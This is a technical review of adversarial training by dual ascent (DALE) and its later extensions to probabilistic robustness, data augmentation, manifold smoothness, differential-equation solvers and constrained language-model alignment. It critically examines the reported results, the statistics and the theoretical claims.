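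Robey and colleagues prove no theorem for deep networks, where the loss is not convex in θ. They argue that gradient descent finds good solutions for large networks in practice, and that with a good solution for the current ν, the measured constraint violation can serve as the gradient for updating ν. Like Chamon and Ribeiro in 2020, they use a small step for ν so that the network can adapt as ν changes. But DALE takes only one gradient step, or at most an epoch of them, before each change of ν, so the 2020 guarantee doesn't cover it.

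## What the 2021 experiments measured, and what later tests add

No theorem covers DALE on a deep network, so the case for using it there rests on experiments. On MNIST, Robey and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to withstand changes of up to 8/255. They attacked every classifier with FGSM, which takes one step, and with PGD, which took 10 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

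The researchers reran the competing methods with public code instead of copying published numbers. The main ones were PGD training, TRADES with β = 6, and MART, a related method that gives extra weight to images the classifier gets wrong. TRADES and MART kept the penalty weights their inventors had recommended. For DALE, the researchers searched over ρ, the step size of ν, and the noise level. They chose settings by accuracy under PGD on a small validation set, which favours settings that do well against PGD in particular.

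Robey adds in his dissertation that the experiments also used early stopping, so each reported accuracy comes from the checkpoint that did best on the validation set. In the run he plots, accuracy jumps near epoch 150, when the learning rate first drops. The published classifiers may therefore come from the middle of training, before the dual iteration had finished.

### The main comparison

These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent of test images classified correctly:

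| Training method | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 28 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 55.2 | 49.6 | 422 |
| MART | 78.9 | 55.6 | 49.8 | 314 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 421 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 423 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 421 |

DALE's clearest advantage over TRADES and MART is on clean images. At ρ = 0.8, its clean accuracy is 4.3 points higher than that of TRADES and 6.1 points higher than that of MART, with about the same accuracy under PGD attack. PGD training keeps more clean accuracy than TRADES and MART but is less robust. At its best ρ, DALE beats all the baselines under PGD attack, but MART has the highest FGSM accuracy in the table, so Robey and colleagues' claim that DALE beat all the baselines against both attacks holds only for PGD.

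The tables have no error bars, and there is no sign of repeated runs. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so DALE's lead over MART at ρ = 0.8 is 30 images, or 0.3 points. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 15% of the images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.4 points, which is more than this lead. The 1.9-point lead at ρ = 1.1 is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but part of it could still come from the random initialization of training, which only repeated runs would show.

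Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The row with 51.7% is labelled ρ = 1.0 in the main comparison but 1.1 in two appendix tables. The label 1.1 must be right, because the sweep over ρ has a separate row for 1.0, with 51.2%. At ρ = 0.8, the clean accuracy is 85.0% in two tables but 83.8% in the sweep, although the accuracies under attack match. This discrepancy affects the paper's headline claim that DALE with ρ = 0.8 is the only method above both 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy. The claim holds in any case for ρ = 0.7, where the sweep has 85.3% and 50.3%.

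On MNIST, DALE and TRADES are nearly tied. DALE with ρ = 1.0 classified 99.1% of clean images correctly and 94.5% under ten-step PGD, against 98.9% and 94.0% for TRADES. Ordinary training reached 99.3% on clean images and 1.5% under PGD. The network trained on FGSM got 98.1% of FGSM images right but only 13.0% of PGD images, which shows that testing with a weak attack can overstate robustness.

### What the constraint level does

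The sweep over ρ is the most direct evidence that the constraint does something useful. Here are some of its rows, with accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD:

| ρ | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 PGD | ResNet-50 clean | ResNet-50 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 1.5 | 93.8 | 16.7 |
| 0.3 | 88.7 | 31.2 | 90.1 | 24.8 |
| 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 | 86.5 | 42.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.6 | 49.0 | 86.1 | 52.0 |
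| 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 | 84.7 | 51.4 |
| 0.9 | 83.8 | 51.3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 49.9 |

A higher limit ρ gives lower clean accuracy on both networks. At every value of ρ in the full sweep, the two networks' clean accuracies are within 1.7 points of each other. That supports the argument for constraints over penalties, since someone who finds a suitable ρ on the small network can expect similar clean accuracy on the large one. Robust accuracy doesn't transfer as well, with a gap of almost six points between the two networks at ρ = 0.5.

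ResNet-50 at ρ = 0.6 has better clean and robust accuracy than any DALE row in the main comparison. But the researchers published no ResNet-50 results for TRADES, MART or PGD training, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the larger network. I would also be careful with a single run, because such a small change in the limit, from ρ = 0.5 to ρ = 0.6, doesn't easily explain the jump from 42.6% to 52.0%.

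In theory, a higher ρ can only lower the best robust loss, because it allows more classifiers. On ResNet-50, however, robust accuracy falls from 52.0% at ρ = 0.6 to 49.9% at ρ = 1.1. Accuracy can fall while the loss improves because the robust loss in these runs is the KL divergence, which does not depend on the labels. At ρ = 2.30 the constraint starts to allow the useless classifier that gives the same output for every input, so robust accuracy must start to fall at some ρ below that.

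The KL divergence also explains how a classifier can be 99.1% accurate on MNIST when the limit on its cross-entropy is as loose as 1.0. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.37 on every image, and each of the other nine classes 0.07, makes no mistakes but has a cross-entropy of about 1.0. Flat outputs like these make the KL divergence easier to reduce, so minimizing it favors using whatever slack the limit leaves.

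Robey and colleagues plotted the nominal loss on the training data against its limit, ρ, but didn't report the nominal loss on test data. The experiments show that ρ controls the trade-off in practice, but they don't test Proposition 4.4, which bounds the loss on new data.

### Sampling steps and running time

The researchers also varied the number of Langevin steps in DALE, with ρ fixed at 1.0, and the number of gradient steps in PGD training:

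| Steps | PGD training, clean | PGD training, 20-step PGD | DALE, clean | DALE, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 47.9 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 48.1 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |

DALE with three steps is slightly more accurate on clean images than PGD training with ten, and two points more accurate under attack. This may be the paper's most practical result. With ten steps, 200 epochs of DALE take 23.5 hours, about 47% longer than the 16 hours for PGD training. The paper gives no timings for three steps, but most of the training time goes into the steps, so a three-step DALE run should take less than half as long as a ten-step one.

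The short runs search less thoroughly than the long ones and also use smaller perturbations. With steps of 2/255, an attack that starts at or near the clean image needs four steps to reach the edge of Δ, so one-step training uses perturbations of at most about 2/255. This would explain why one-step PGD training keeps 92.9% clean accuracy but is only 23.7% accurate under the full attack.

DALE and TRADES take the same time because both search for perturbations with the KL divergence, and the updates of ν add almost no time to a run. But the sweep used to choose ρ has eleven values, so repeating it on ResNet-18 would take about 258 hours on the same hardware, as long as a sweep over eleven penalty weights.

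### Where the gain comes from

Unlike PGD training, DALE has a constraint with an adaptive weight, uses the KL divergence in place of cross-entropy, and adds noise to the steps. An ablation (a rerun with one component removed) can separate these effects. Robey and colleagues published one in which they kept the weight ν fixed throughout training. With ν = 0.1, the classifier was 86.4% accurate on clean images and 49.5% accurate under 20-step PGD.

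They concluded that DALE's robustness depends on updating ν, because no fixed value matched the best adaptive runs. The evidence for this is thin. Fixed ν = 0.1 has higher clean and robust accuracy than the adaptive runs with ρ = 0.5 (86.0% and 48.4%) and ρ = 0.6 (85.6% and 49.0%). Compared with ρ = 0.8, its robust accuracy is 0.6 points lower and its clean accuracy 1.4 points higher. The search also stopped too soon. They tried ν from 0.1 to 1.0, and robust accuracy was highest at 0.1 and only 45.8% at 1.0, so a weight of 0.05 might well have done better still.

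The adaptive weight saves a search only if the limit ρ on the nominal loss is given in advance. A user who wants the best combination of nominal and robust accuracy has to search over ρ just as they would over a fixed weight ν.

The fixed-weight runs also cast doubt on the comparison with TRADES. The TRADES objective with β = 6 is six times the DALE objective with ν = 1/6, and the ablation has runs on either side of that weight:

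| Run | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.7 | 49.6 |

The objectives are almost the same except for scale, and the robust accuracies agree, but the clean accuracies differ by about six points. The adaptive weight can't be the cause, because these DALE runs don't use one. The noise is also an unlikely cause, because inside the sign function it is too weak to change more than a few steps.

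The scale itself is one possible explanation. If TRADES and DALE share a learning rate and a weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero), dividing the loss by six makes the weight decay six times as strong relative to the loss. Differences between the two implementations may also matter. A fair test would tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for TRADES.

The comparison with PGD training changes the loss as well as the noise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. Robey and colleagues varied the noise level but didn't report a run with zero noise and everything else unchanged. Their results therefore don't rule out that the gains come entirely from the KL divergence, the constraint and the training recipe, rather than from the sampling.

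### Why 20 steps of PGD are not enough

All these robust accuracies depend on the attack used to measure them. Croce and Hein had documented PGD's failures in 2020, more than a year before the DALE paper.

The loss can mislead PGD even when it finds the true maximum. Suppose that a perturbation can leave a three-class classifier with one of two outputs, where the first number is the probability of the correct class:

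| Output after the perturbation | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | right |
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |

PGD with cross-entropy can select a perturbation that has a higher loss but is still classified correctly, so the image is counted as robust even though another perturbation with a lower loss fools the classifier. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) proposes a training method in which the attacker maximises the classification error directly while the classifier minimises an ordinary loss. In its experiments, this method avoided the robust overfitting that occurred with PGD training.

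Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each classifier. Two of them are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from the scores *z* that the network computes before it converts them to probabilities. In its simplest form this loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

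where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so large scores can't stall this attack the way they can stall PGD.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so hiding gradients does not protect a classifier from it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The resulting accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a fifth attack might succeed.

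*Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of training methods, calls AutoAttack the standard benchmark and warns that a classifier robust to PGD may fail against other attacks. Robey and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack in their 2021 experiments. Robey reprinted the 2021 tables in his dissertation without adding AutoAttack results, although a later chapter compares a new attack with AutoAttack. There appears to be no published AutoAttack result for DALE.

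This leaves the ranking uncertain. TRADES, MART and DALE with ρ = 0.8 are within half a point of one another under PGD, so a stronger attack could change their order by lowering one method's accuracy a point more than the others'. The advantage on clean images doesn't depend on the attack.

The dissertation's wording is also more cautious, and it fits the numbers better. The 2021 paper concludes that DALE "outperforms the state-of-the-art on standard benchmarks", whereas the wording in the dissertation is that it "performs similarly, and in some cases outperforms".

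### Later tests

The main later test of DALE comes from four of its own authors. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, used it as a baseline for a new method that asks for robustness to most perturbations instead of all. They trained ResNet-18 for 115 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, again with changes of up to 8/255:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD | SVHN clean | SVHN under PGD |
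|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.4 | 47.1 | 91.2 | 44.9 |
| TRADES | 80.4 | 48.5 | 86.2 | 54.9 |
| MART | 81.5 | 48.9 | 90.2 | 45.2 |
| DALE | 84.8 | 50.0 | 93.9 | 52.0 |

In the CIFAR-10 repeat, DALE scored almost the same as in 2021, while its baselines scored about one point lower under attack. That one-point drop roughly indicates how much these results vary with the training schedule, and it is larger than DALE's original lead over MART at ρ = 0.8. The repeat is encouraging but not independent, because both papers use the same code repository.

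On SVHN, TRADES is 2.9 points more robust than DALE but 7.7 points less accurate on clean images, so the better choice depends on how often the classifier will face an attack. This test has no DALE result for MNIST.

The 2022 paper lists ρ = 0.1 for DALE on all datasets and reports 84.8% clean accuracy and 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the 2021 sweep, ρ = 0.1 gave 93.0% and 1.5% on that dataset. The 2022 figures look much more like the 2021 results for ρ = 0.8, so the stated value is probably a mistake. If it isn't, some other difference in the set-up must have changed the effect of ρ.

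In 2022 Robey and colleagues also measured accuracy under uniformly random perturbations, which is relevant to the idea of sampling from a spread-out distribution. On CIFAR-10, DALE's accuracy under these perturbations was 84.7%, only 0.1 points below its clean accuracy, whereas PGD lowered it by almost 35 points. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 91.3% under random perturbations and to 1.3% under PGD. Random perturbations in 3,072 dimensions are a very weak test, as expected from the calculation for the over-smoothed distribution.

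DALE seems to have had little use as a baseline outside this group. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) covers four benchmark methods, including TRADES and MART, and 18 recent methods that address the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it does not include DALE. The omission is not evidence against DALE, but it means that the paper does not fill the gaps in the 2021 evaluation.

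### CIFAR-10 robustness since 2021

The best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are now far above anything in the 2021 comparison. In May 2026 CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker, listed AutoAttack results of 66.1% for a 2021 model by Gowal and colleagues, 70.7% for a 2023 model by Wang and colleagues, and 71.1% for a 2023 model by Peng and colleagues. The list is probably incomplete, so the record may be higher. DALE's best figure on ResNet-18 is 51.7%, under a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

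Most of this difference comes from network size, training data and architecture, and has little to do with how the two losses are weighted. All three models are WideResNet-70-16 networks, which have about 267 million parameters, compared with 11 million for ResNet-18. Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also trained on millions of additional images from generative models, and Peng and colleagues changed the network's design.

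Larger networks and extra data had already produced large gains before the DALE paper came out. An early version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, had a WideResNet-70-16 from October 2020 at the top, with 91.1% clean and 65.9% robust accuracy. Its developers trained it with extra images and reported about 57% robust accuracy for the same network without them. A smaller WideResNet-28-10 from the same month, with 37 million parameters, had 89.5% clean and 62.8% robust accuracy.

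More data and larger networks thus raised clean and robust accuracy together, while changing ρ or β mostly raises one and lowers the other. The training objective changed much less. Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used TRADES with a fixed weight. A dual variable could replace that weight with the rest of the training unchanged, but DALE's 2021 results don't show whether this would help, because they come from a small network trained without extra data.

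## 2022 to 2025: the same method with other perturbations and requirements

The argument that turns a worst case into a distribution λ applies whenever a loss has to stay low at every point of some set, so the perturbations don't have to be small changes to pixels. From 2022 on, researchers applied it to image transformations, to the slope of a function, and to the points where a differential equation must hold. Some of these sets have only two to four dimensions, so sampling in proportion to the loss can find high-loss points that it would practically never find in the 3,072 dimensions of a small image. The first extension kept the pixel changes but relaxed the requirement that the loss stay low at every point.

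### Robustness to most perturbations

The robust loss of a data point is the lowest ceiling that holds for the loss at every perturbation in Δ. In 2022 Robey and colleagues asked for a ceiling that holds for all but a chosen fraction *q* of the perturbations (they write this fraction as ρ):

$$\ell_q(x,y)=\min\Big\{u:\ \Pr_{\delta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)>u\big]\le q\Big\}$$

Robey and colleagues take the probability over a fixed distribution on Δ, which is uniform in their experiments. For the error rate, an image counts as a failure only if more than a fraction *q* of its perturbations cause a misclassification. With *q* = 0, the loss may exceed the ceiling only on a set of zero volume, and the densities of Proposition 3.1 also miss only sets of this kind. With *q* = 1/2, the loss is the median over perturbations. This can differ from the average loss even when the distribution of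 δ is symmetric, although Robey and colleagues equate the two in that case. For example, if the loss is δ² and δ is uniform between −1 and 1, the median is 1/4 and the average is 1/3.

This loss is hard to minimise, because it isn't convex and its gradient depends on a single perturbation. Robey and colleagues therefore trained on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from portfolio theory. It is the average loss over the worst fraction *q* of perturbations:

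$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{a}\Big\{a+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-a\big]_+\Big\}$$

CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on $\ell_q$. In the earlier example, where the loss is δ on $[0,1]$, setting $q = 0.1$ gives $\ell_q = 0.9$ and a CVaR of 0.95.

CVaR is also the largest expected loss under any λ whose density is at most 1/*q* times the uniform density. Proposition 3.2 instead limits the integral of the squared density, so the two regularise λ similarly. In high dimensions, both can give a loss far below the worst case. For example, when the loss is the average of 3,072 coordinates, the worst 1% of perturbations have an average loss of about 0.514, while the worst case is 1.

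The training algorithm draws 20 uniform perturbations for each image, adjusts *a* by gradient steps, and updates the classifier on the perturbations whose loss exceeds *a*. It uses no Langevin steps and no dual variable.

**Accuracy.** Robey and colleagues proved that probabilistic robustness costs almost nothing in high dimensions, in a setting with two normally distributed classes, a linear classifier, and perturbations of length at most ε. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbations form a cap of the ball Δ. If the classifier may ignore a cap with a fraction *q* of the volume, it has to withstand a shift of only about

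$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt d}\,z_q$$

where *d* is the dimension and $z_q$ is 2.33 for *q* = 0.01. With *d* = 3,072 this is 4% of ε. Suppose the classes are equally common, each class mean lies at distance 2 from the midpoint, and ε = 1. The best clean error is then 2.3%, the best error for *q* = 0.01 is 2.5%, and the best error against the worst case is 15.9%.

The loss in accuracy shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed *q* above zero, but so does the protection. For a linear classifier to withstand perturbations of even size ε/2 in 3,072 dimensions, *q* would have to be below $10^{-191}$. Probabilistic robustness is a sensible requirement for non-adversarial noise, such as sensor errors, but not for attacks.

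**Sample complexity.** Robey and colleagues claimed that probabilistically robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. Their proof constructs one class of classifiers for each small fraction $q_0$. The classifiers differ only in small pockets of errors around $m=\lceil\log_2(1/q_0)\rceil+1$ points. With $q=0$, errors in any pocket count as a failure, so the class can produce all $2^m$ patterns of failure and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to $m$. With $q$ between $q_0$ and $1-q_0$, the pockets are small enough to be ignored, and a constant number of samples is enough. The reduction in this construction grows only with the logarithm of $1/q_0$, so needing a hundred times fewer samples requires $q_0\approx10^{-30}$.

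The result shows only that such classes exist. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) proves that the general claim is false. For every *q*, the loss $\ell_q$ can be arbitrarily more complex than the class. If the perturbations are arbitrary, a learner that must return a member of the class can fail even when the class has finite VC dimension.

On CIFAR-10, the method had 93.8% clean accuracy, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training. For 88.6% of the test images, it correctly classified at least 99% of random perturbations, against 79.2% for ordinary training and 82.9% for DALE, the best of the other methods. (Robey and colleagues describe the lead over DALE as more than six points, but it is 5.65 in their table.) Its accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.7%, against 1.3% for ordinary training. On MNIST, its accuracy under PGD was 26.0%, against 94.5% for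 PGD training.

It isn't clear how much of the gain under random perturbations comes from CVaR. Robey and colleagues chose *q* by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, and larger values tended to work better. At *q* = 0.01, 20 random draws all miss the worst 1% of perturbations 82% of the time. Above *q* = 1, the CVaR formula has no minimum, because lowering *a* always lowers the expression. Once *a* is below every sampled loss, the update has the same direction as ordinary noise augmentation. Robey and colleagues didn't report which values they selected, so the results may come more from using 20 draws per image than from concentrating on the worst ones.

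Another odd consequence of the definition is that a classifier can get an image wrong and still count as robust on it, if it is right on nearly all perturbed versions of the image. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) modifies the definition for two-class problems, proves that optimal classifiers exist, and interprets the modified penalty as a kind of perimeter. *PRBench* (2025) compares adversarial training with training for probabilistic robustness on seven datasets. It combines seven measures, including PGD accuracy and training time, into a score with adjustable weights, because a safety-critical system may need protection from attacks more than a consumer product does.

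### Sampling image transformations

Data augmentation usually draws its transformations from a fixed distribution. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) uses the classifier's loss to determine the distribution. A perturbation is one of 14 operations, such as rotation, shear or a change of contrast, at one of 30 strengths. Training minimises the nominal loss while keeping the average loss on the sampled transformations below a limit. The two losses have the opposite roles in DALE.

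Hounie and colleagues wanted invariance, meaning that transforming an image should barely change the loss. They bounded the change by the sum of the losses on the original and transformed images. This bound is crude because a classifier with a loss of 1 on both images is perfectly invariant, yet the bound is 2. The constraint therefore limits the loss on transformed images, which isn't the same as limiting the change.

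The method samples transformations in proportion to the loss, using the over-smoothed density of 2021. It uses a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which needs only loss values, because a Langevin sampler needs gradients and many image operations don't provide them. The sampler starts from a random transformation and proposes another at random. It accepts the proposal if the new loss is higher, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new loss divided by the old one.

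The experiments used two proposals per image. In the example with loss δ on $[0,1]$, one proposal raises the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.611, two raise it to 0.646, and exact sampling would raise it to 0.667. Two proposals therefore give most of the increase that exact sampling would, although the worst loss is 1.

Hounie and colleagues proved no new theorem. They relied on *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* for the size of the duality gap, and stated that a small gap doesn't guarantee that the trained model is near-optimal or feasible. Their printed formula for the smoothed λ adds the squared integral to an objective that λ maximises. This would reward concentration, so the sign should be negative.

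The main comparison was with TrivialAugment, which picks one operation and its strength uniformly at random. These are the test accuracies for Wide-ResNets with the wider range of strengths:

| Dataset and network | TrivialAugment | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40-2 | 96.32 | 97.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | 97.46 | 97.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 40-2 | 79.86 | 81.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 28-10 | 84.33 | 84.89 |
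| SVHN, 28-10 | 98.11 | 98.01 |

The gains on CIFAR are small, but they exceed the 95% confidence intervals over five runs, which are at most ±0.24 points. The slight drop in accuracy on SVHN may come from the transformations, since a rotation of up to 135 degrees can make a 6 look like a 9. With the narrower range of strengths, the method was also less accurate than DeepAA, a learned policy, on CIFAR-100 with the larger network (83.53% against 84.02%).

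Hounie and colleagues tested the value of sampling more directly by keeping the constraint but replacing their loss-based sampler with uniform draws. The loss-based sampler gave lower test errors at the same constraint levels. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because a given level is easier to meet on average transformations than on high-loss ones. Where the difference was largest, the dual variable had fallen to zero for uniform draws, so the classifier finished training without augmentation.

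Training with the dual variable ν as a weight is the same as transforming each image with probability ν/(1 + ν). Hounie and colleagues chose the constraint level for the smaller network by a grid search over eight values. For other networks they adjusted it until ν ended near 0.1, which corresponds to transforming about 9% of the images. During training, ν usually rose until the classifier met the constraint and then declined. This resembles hand-designed schedules that start with mild transformations, make them harder, and ease off at the end. The method produces such a schedule automatically, but the constraint level still has to be tuned.

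### Smoothness along the data

*Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds* (Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines a function as smooth if its output never changes quickly as the input moves along the data. It assumes that the inputs lie on a manifold, a low-dimensional curved surface inside the space of all inputs, and measures distance along that surface. This matters when two classes form interlocking half-moons. The tips are close in the plane but far apart along the data, so a smooth function can still change sharply across the gap.

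Their problem is to find the smallest slope that still allows a good fit:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le\rho,\qquad \|\nabla_{\mathcal M}f_\theta(z)\|^2\le t\ \text{ for almost every }z$$

Here $\nabla_{\mathcal M}$ is the gradient along the manifold. The same upper bound *t* applies at every point, so this is a semi-infinite program in the classical sense. The dual weights must add up to 1 for the same reason as in Proposition 3.1, but here a single λ distributes weight over all the data instead of over the perturbations of one data point.

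Training weights each data point instead of sampling from this λ. The weight rises in proportion to the squared slope at that point, and a projection keeps the average weight at 1. A dual variable ν controls the weight on the data-fitting loss. The method estimates the slope by comparing the function's outputs at neighbouring data points, giving closer neighbours more influence.

Cerviño and colleagues proved that the optimal value of the sampled dual approaches that of the original problem as the dataset grows and the network becomes more expressive. They also proved that some minimiser nearly satisfies the limit on the loss, and bounded its largest slope by the optimum plus ν times the distance between its sampled loss and the limit.

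However, the proofs assume that the gradients of any two functions in the class differ at each point by at most a constant times the difference in their values there, so two functions that agree at a point must have the same gradient there. Cerviño and colleagues state that networks with smooth activations satisfy this assumption, but tanh(*x*) and tanh(2*x*) violate it, since both are zero at *x* = 0 but have slopes 1 and 2. The guarantees therefore don't cover ordinary networks.

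The slope estimate has a similar problem. Its convergence proof requires λ to stay above a positive constant everywhere, but the optimal λ is zero wherever the slope is below its maximum.

The experiments are small but favourable. They compare the method with ordinary training, with a smoothness penalty that uses straight-line distance, and with manifold regularisation, an older penalty that is equivalent to fixing λ as uniform:

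| Test error | Ordinary | Straight-line penalty | Uniform λ, fixed weight | Learned λ and ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on grass | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Ground robot on pavement | 0.0120 | 0.0065 | 0.0045 | 0.0032 |
| Quadrotor | 0.00666 | 0.00734 | 0.00625 | 0.00237 |

For the ground robot, the network predicted the error of a simple physical model. For the quadrotor, it predicted the next state from the current one. The quadrotor result is the most striking, but it comes from two 12-second flights around similar circles, and the table has no error bars. Cerviño and colleagues also changed λ and the fixed penalty weight together, so it isn't clear which change helped.

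### Sampling where an equation must hold

A partial differential equation relates the rates of change of a quantity, such as temperature, in space and time. A neural network can represent the solution, with position and time as its inputs. The usual method, the physics-informed neural network, picks a set of points and minimises the average squared residual, the amount by which the network violates the equation at each point. The loss also includes the errors at the boundary and the starting time, with fixed weights on the terms. The results depend heavily on these weights and on the choice of points.

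Moro and Chamon (2024), in *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning*, minimised the worst boundary error while keeping the worst squared residual below a limit, with points in space and time as the perturbations. They proved that a function is a weak solution if its worst expected squared residual over all square-integrable densities is zero. A weak solution satisfies the equation after integration against any suitable test function. The result holds for equations of order *k* in at most 4*k* − 1 space dimensions.

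The theorem doesn't support the conclusion they drew from it, that training on a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one, isn't enough. A squared residual can't be negative, so if its uniform average is zero, it is zero almost everywhere, and its worst expectation is also zero. The two differ only when the network can't reach zero. For example, a squared residual of 1 on one hundredth of the domain and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.01 but a worst case of 1.

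They also restated the 2021 formula for λ. For any tolerance, there is a water level below the maximum loss at which the expected loss is within the tolerance of that maximum. They claim an approximation instead of an exact maximum, which avoids the error in Proposition 3.2.

Their algorithm nevertheless uses a water level of zero, the over-smoothed density. This works much better in low dimensions than it does for images. Suppose the squared residual is 1 on one hundredth of the domain and 0.01 elsewhere. Uniform sampling puts 1% of its points in that hundredth, while sampling in proportion to the squared residual puts about half of them there. Moro and Chamon used Metropolis–Hastings again, because a gradient-based sampler would have to differentiate the residual, which already contains derivatives of the network.

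In the tests on single equations, each method used 1,000 points per epoch. R3 is a heuristic that also favours points with high residuals. The table gives the average relative error over ten runs, in per cent:

| Problem | Uniform points | R3 | Constrained, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, speed 30 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Convection, speed 50 | 56.5 | 29.0 | 3.74 |
| Reaction–diffusion, rates 3 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.82 |
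| Reaction–diffusion, rates 3 and 5 | 79.6 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Eikonal equation | 87.1 | 85.5 | 9.95 |

The constrained method does far better than the others on fast convection and the eikonal equation, where they mostly fail. On reaction–diffusion it is slightly worse than R3 in one case and two and a half times worse in the other. It takes about five times as much computation, and the table does not include uniform sampling with five times as many points.

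Another experiment tested the constraint and the sampling separately. On the convection equation with speed 30, the constrained method failed when its points stayed fixed throughout training, but reached an error of 0.97% with sampled points. Uniform points redrawn each epoch gave 1.17% without any constraint, so for this problem drawing new points mattered far more than favouring those with high loss. Adding a worst-case constraint that the solution repeat at the known period also made training with fixed points succeed.

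The method seems to compare better with ordinary training on computation when one network covers a whole family of equations. Moro and Chamon trained one network for all convection speeds from 1 to 30, sampling the speed along with position and time. Ordinary training matched its error only when it used 30 evenly spaced speeds, which took six times as many evaluations of the equation per epoch. The sampler concentrated on early times at first and on high speeds later in training, although it was not programmed to do so.

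They also compared the method with a standard finite-element solver on a family of Helmholtz equations. The network took 31.1 hours to train, about as long as 434 solver runs, and then produced 10,000 solutions in about four minutes. Its average error was 0.013, compared with 0.036 for the solver.

In their last experiments, Moro and Chamon dropped the sampling and gave each training solution its own limit and dual variable. On five tasks, the error was 6% to 23% lower than with minimising the average. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the dual variables were largest for starting conditions of very small or very large magnitude, so they also showed which examples were hard.

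### Learned weights without a worst case

Researchers working on language models have adopted the dual variable but not the perturbations. They usually maximise a reward for helpfulness while keeping the expected cost, a score for harmful answers, below a threshold. One approach trains a reward model and a cost model from human judgements, then fine-tunes the language model on the Lagrangian. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) replaces these steps with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so it needs two trained models instead of three. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), other researchers skip the dual updates and try several fixed values of ν, much as TRADES users do with β.

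These constraints limit an average, so a model can meet them and still give harmful answers to a few prompts. If 1% of answers have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, the average is 0.01, well below a threshold of 0.05. A user who looks for those prompts will see a much higher average cost. A worst-case version would need to search over prompts instead of over Δ.

*Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) combines sampling with a learned ν, but its samples are the output. A diffusion model generates data by removing noise step by step, and this method updates ν after each step so that the generated samples satisfy constraints on average. One network covers all values of ν, so the method can adapt to a new constraint limit without retraining. In tests that included wireless power control and portfolio construction, it matched a strengthened form of dual training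 with less than a tenth of the outer training iterations.

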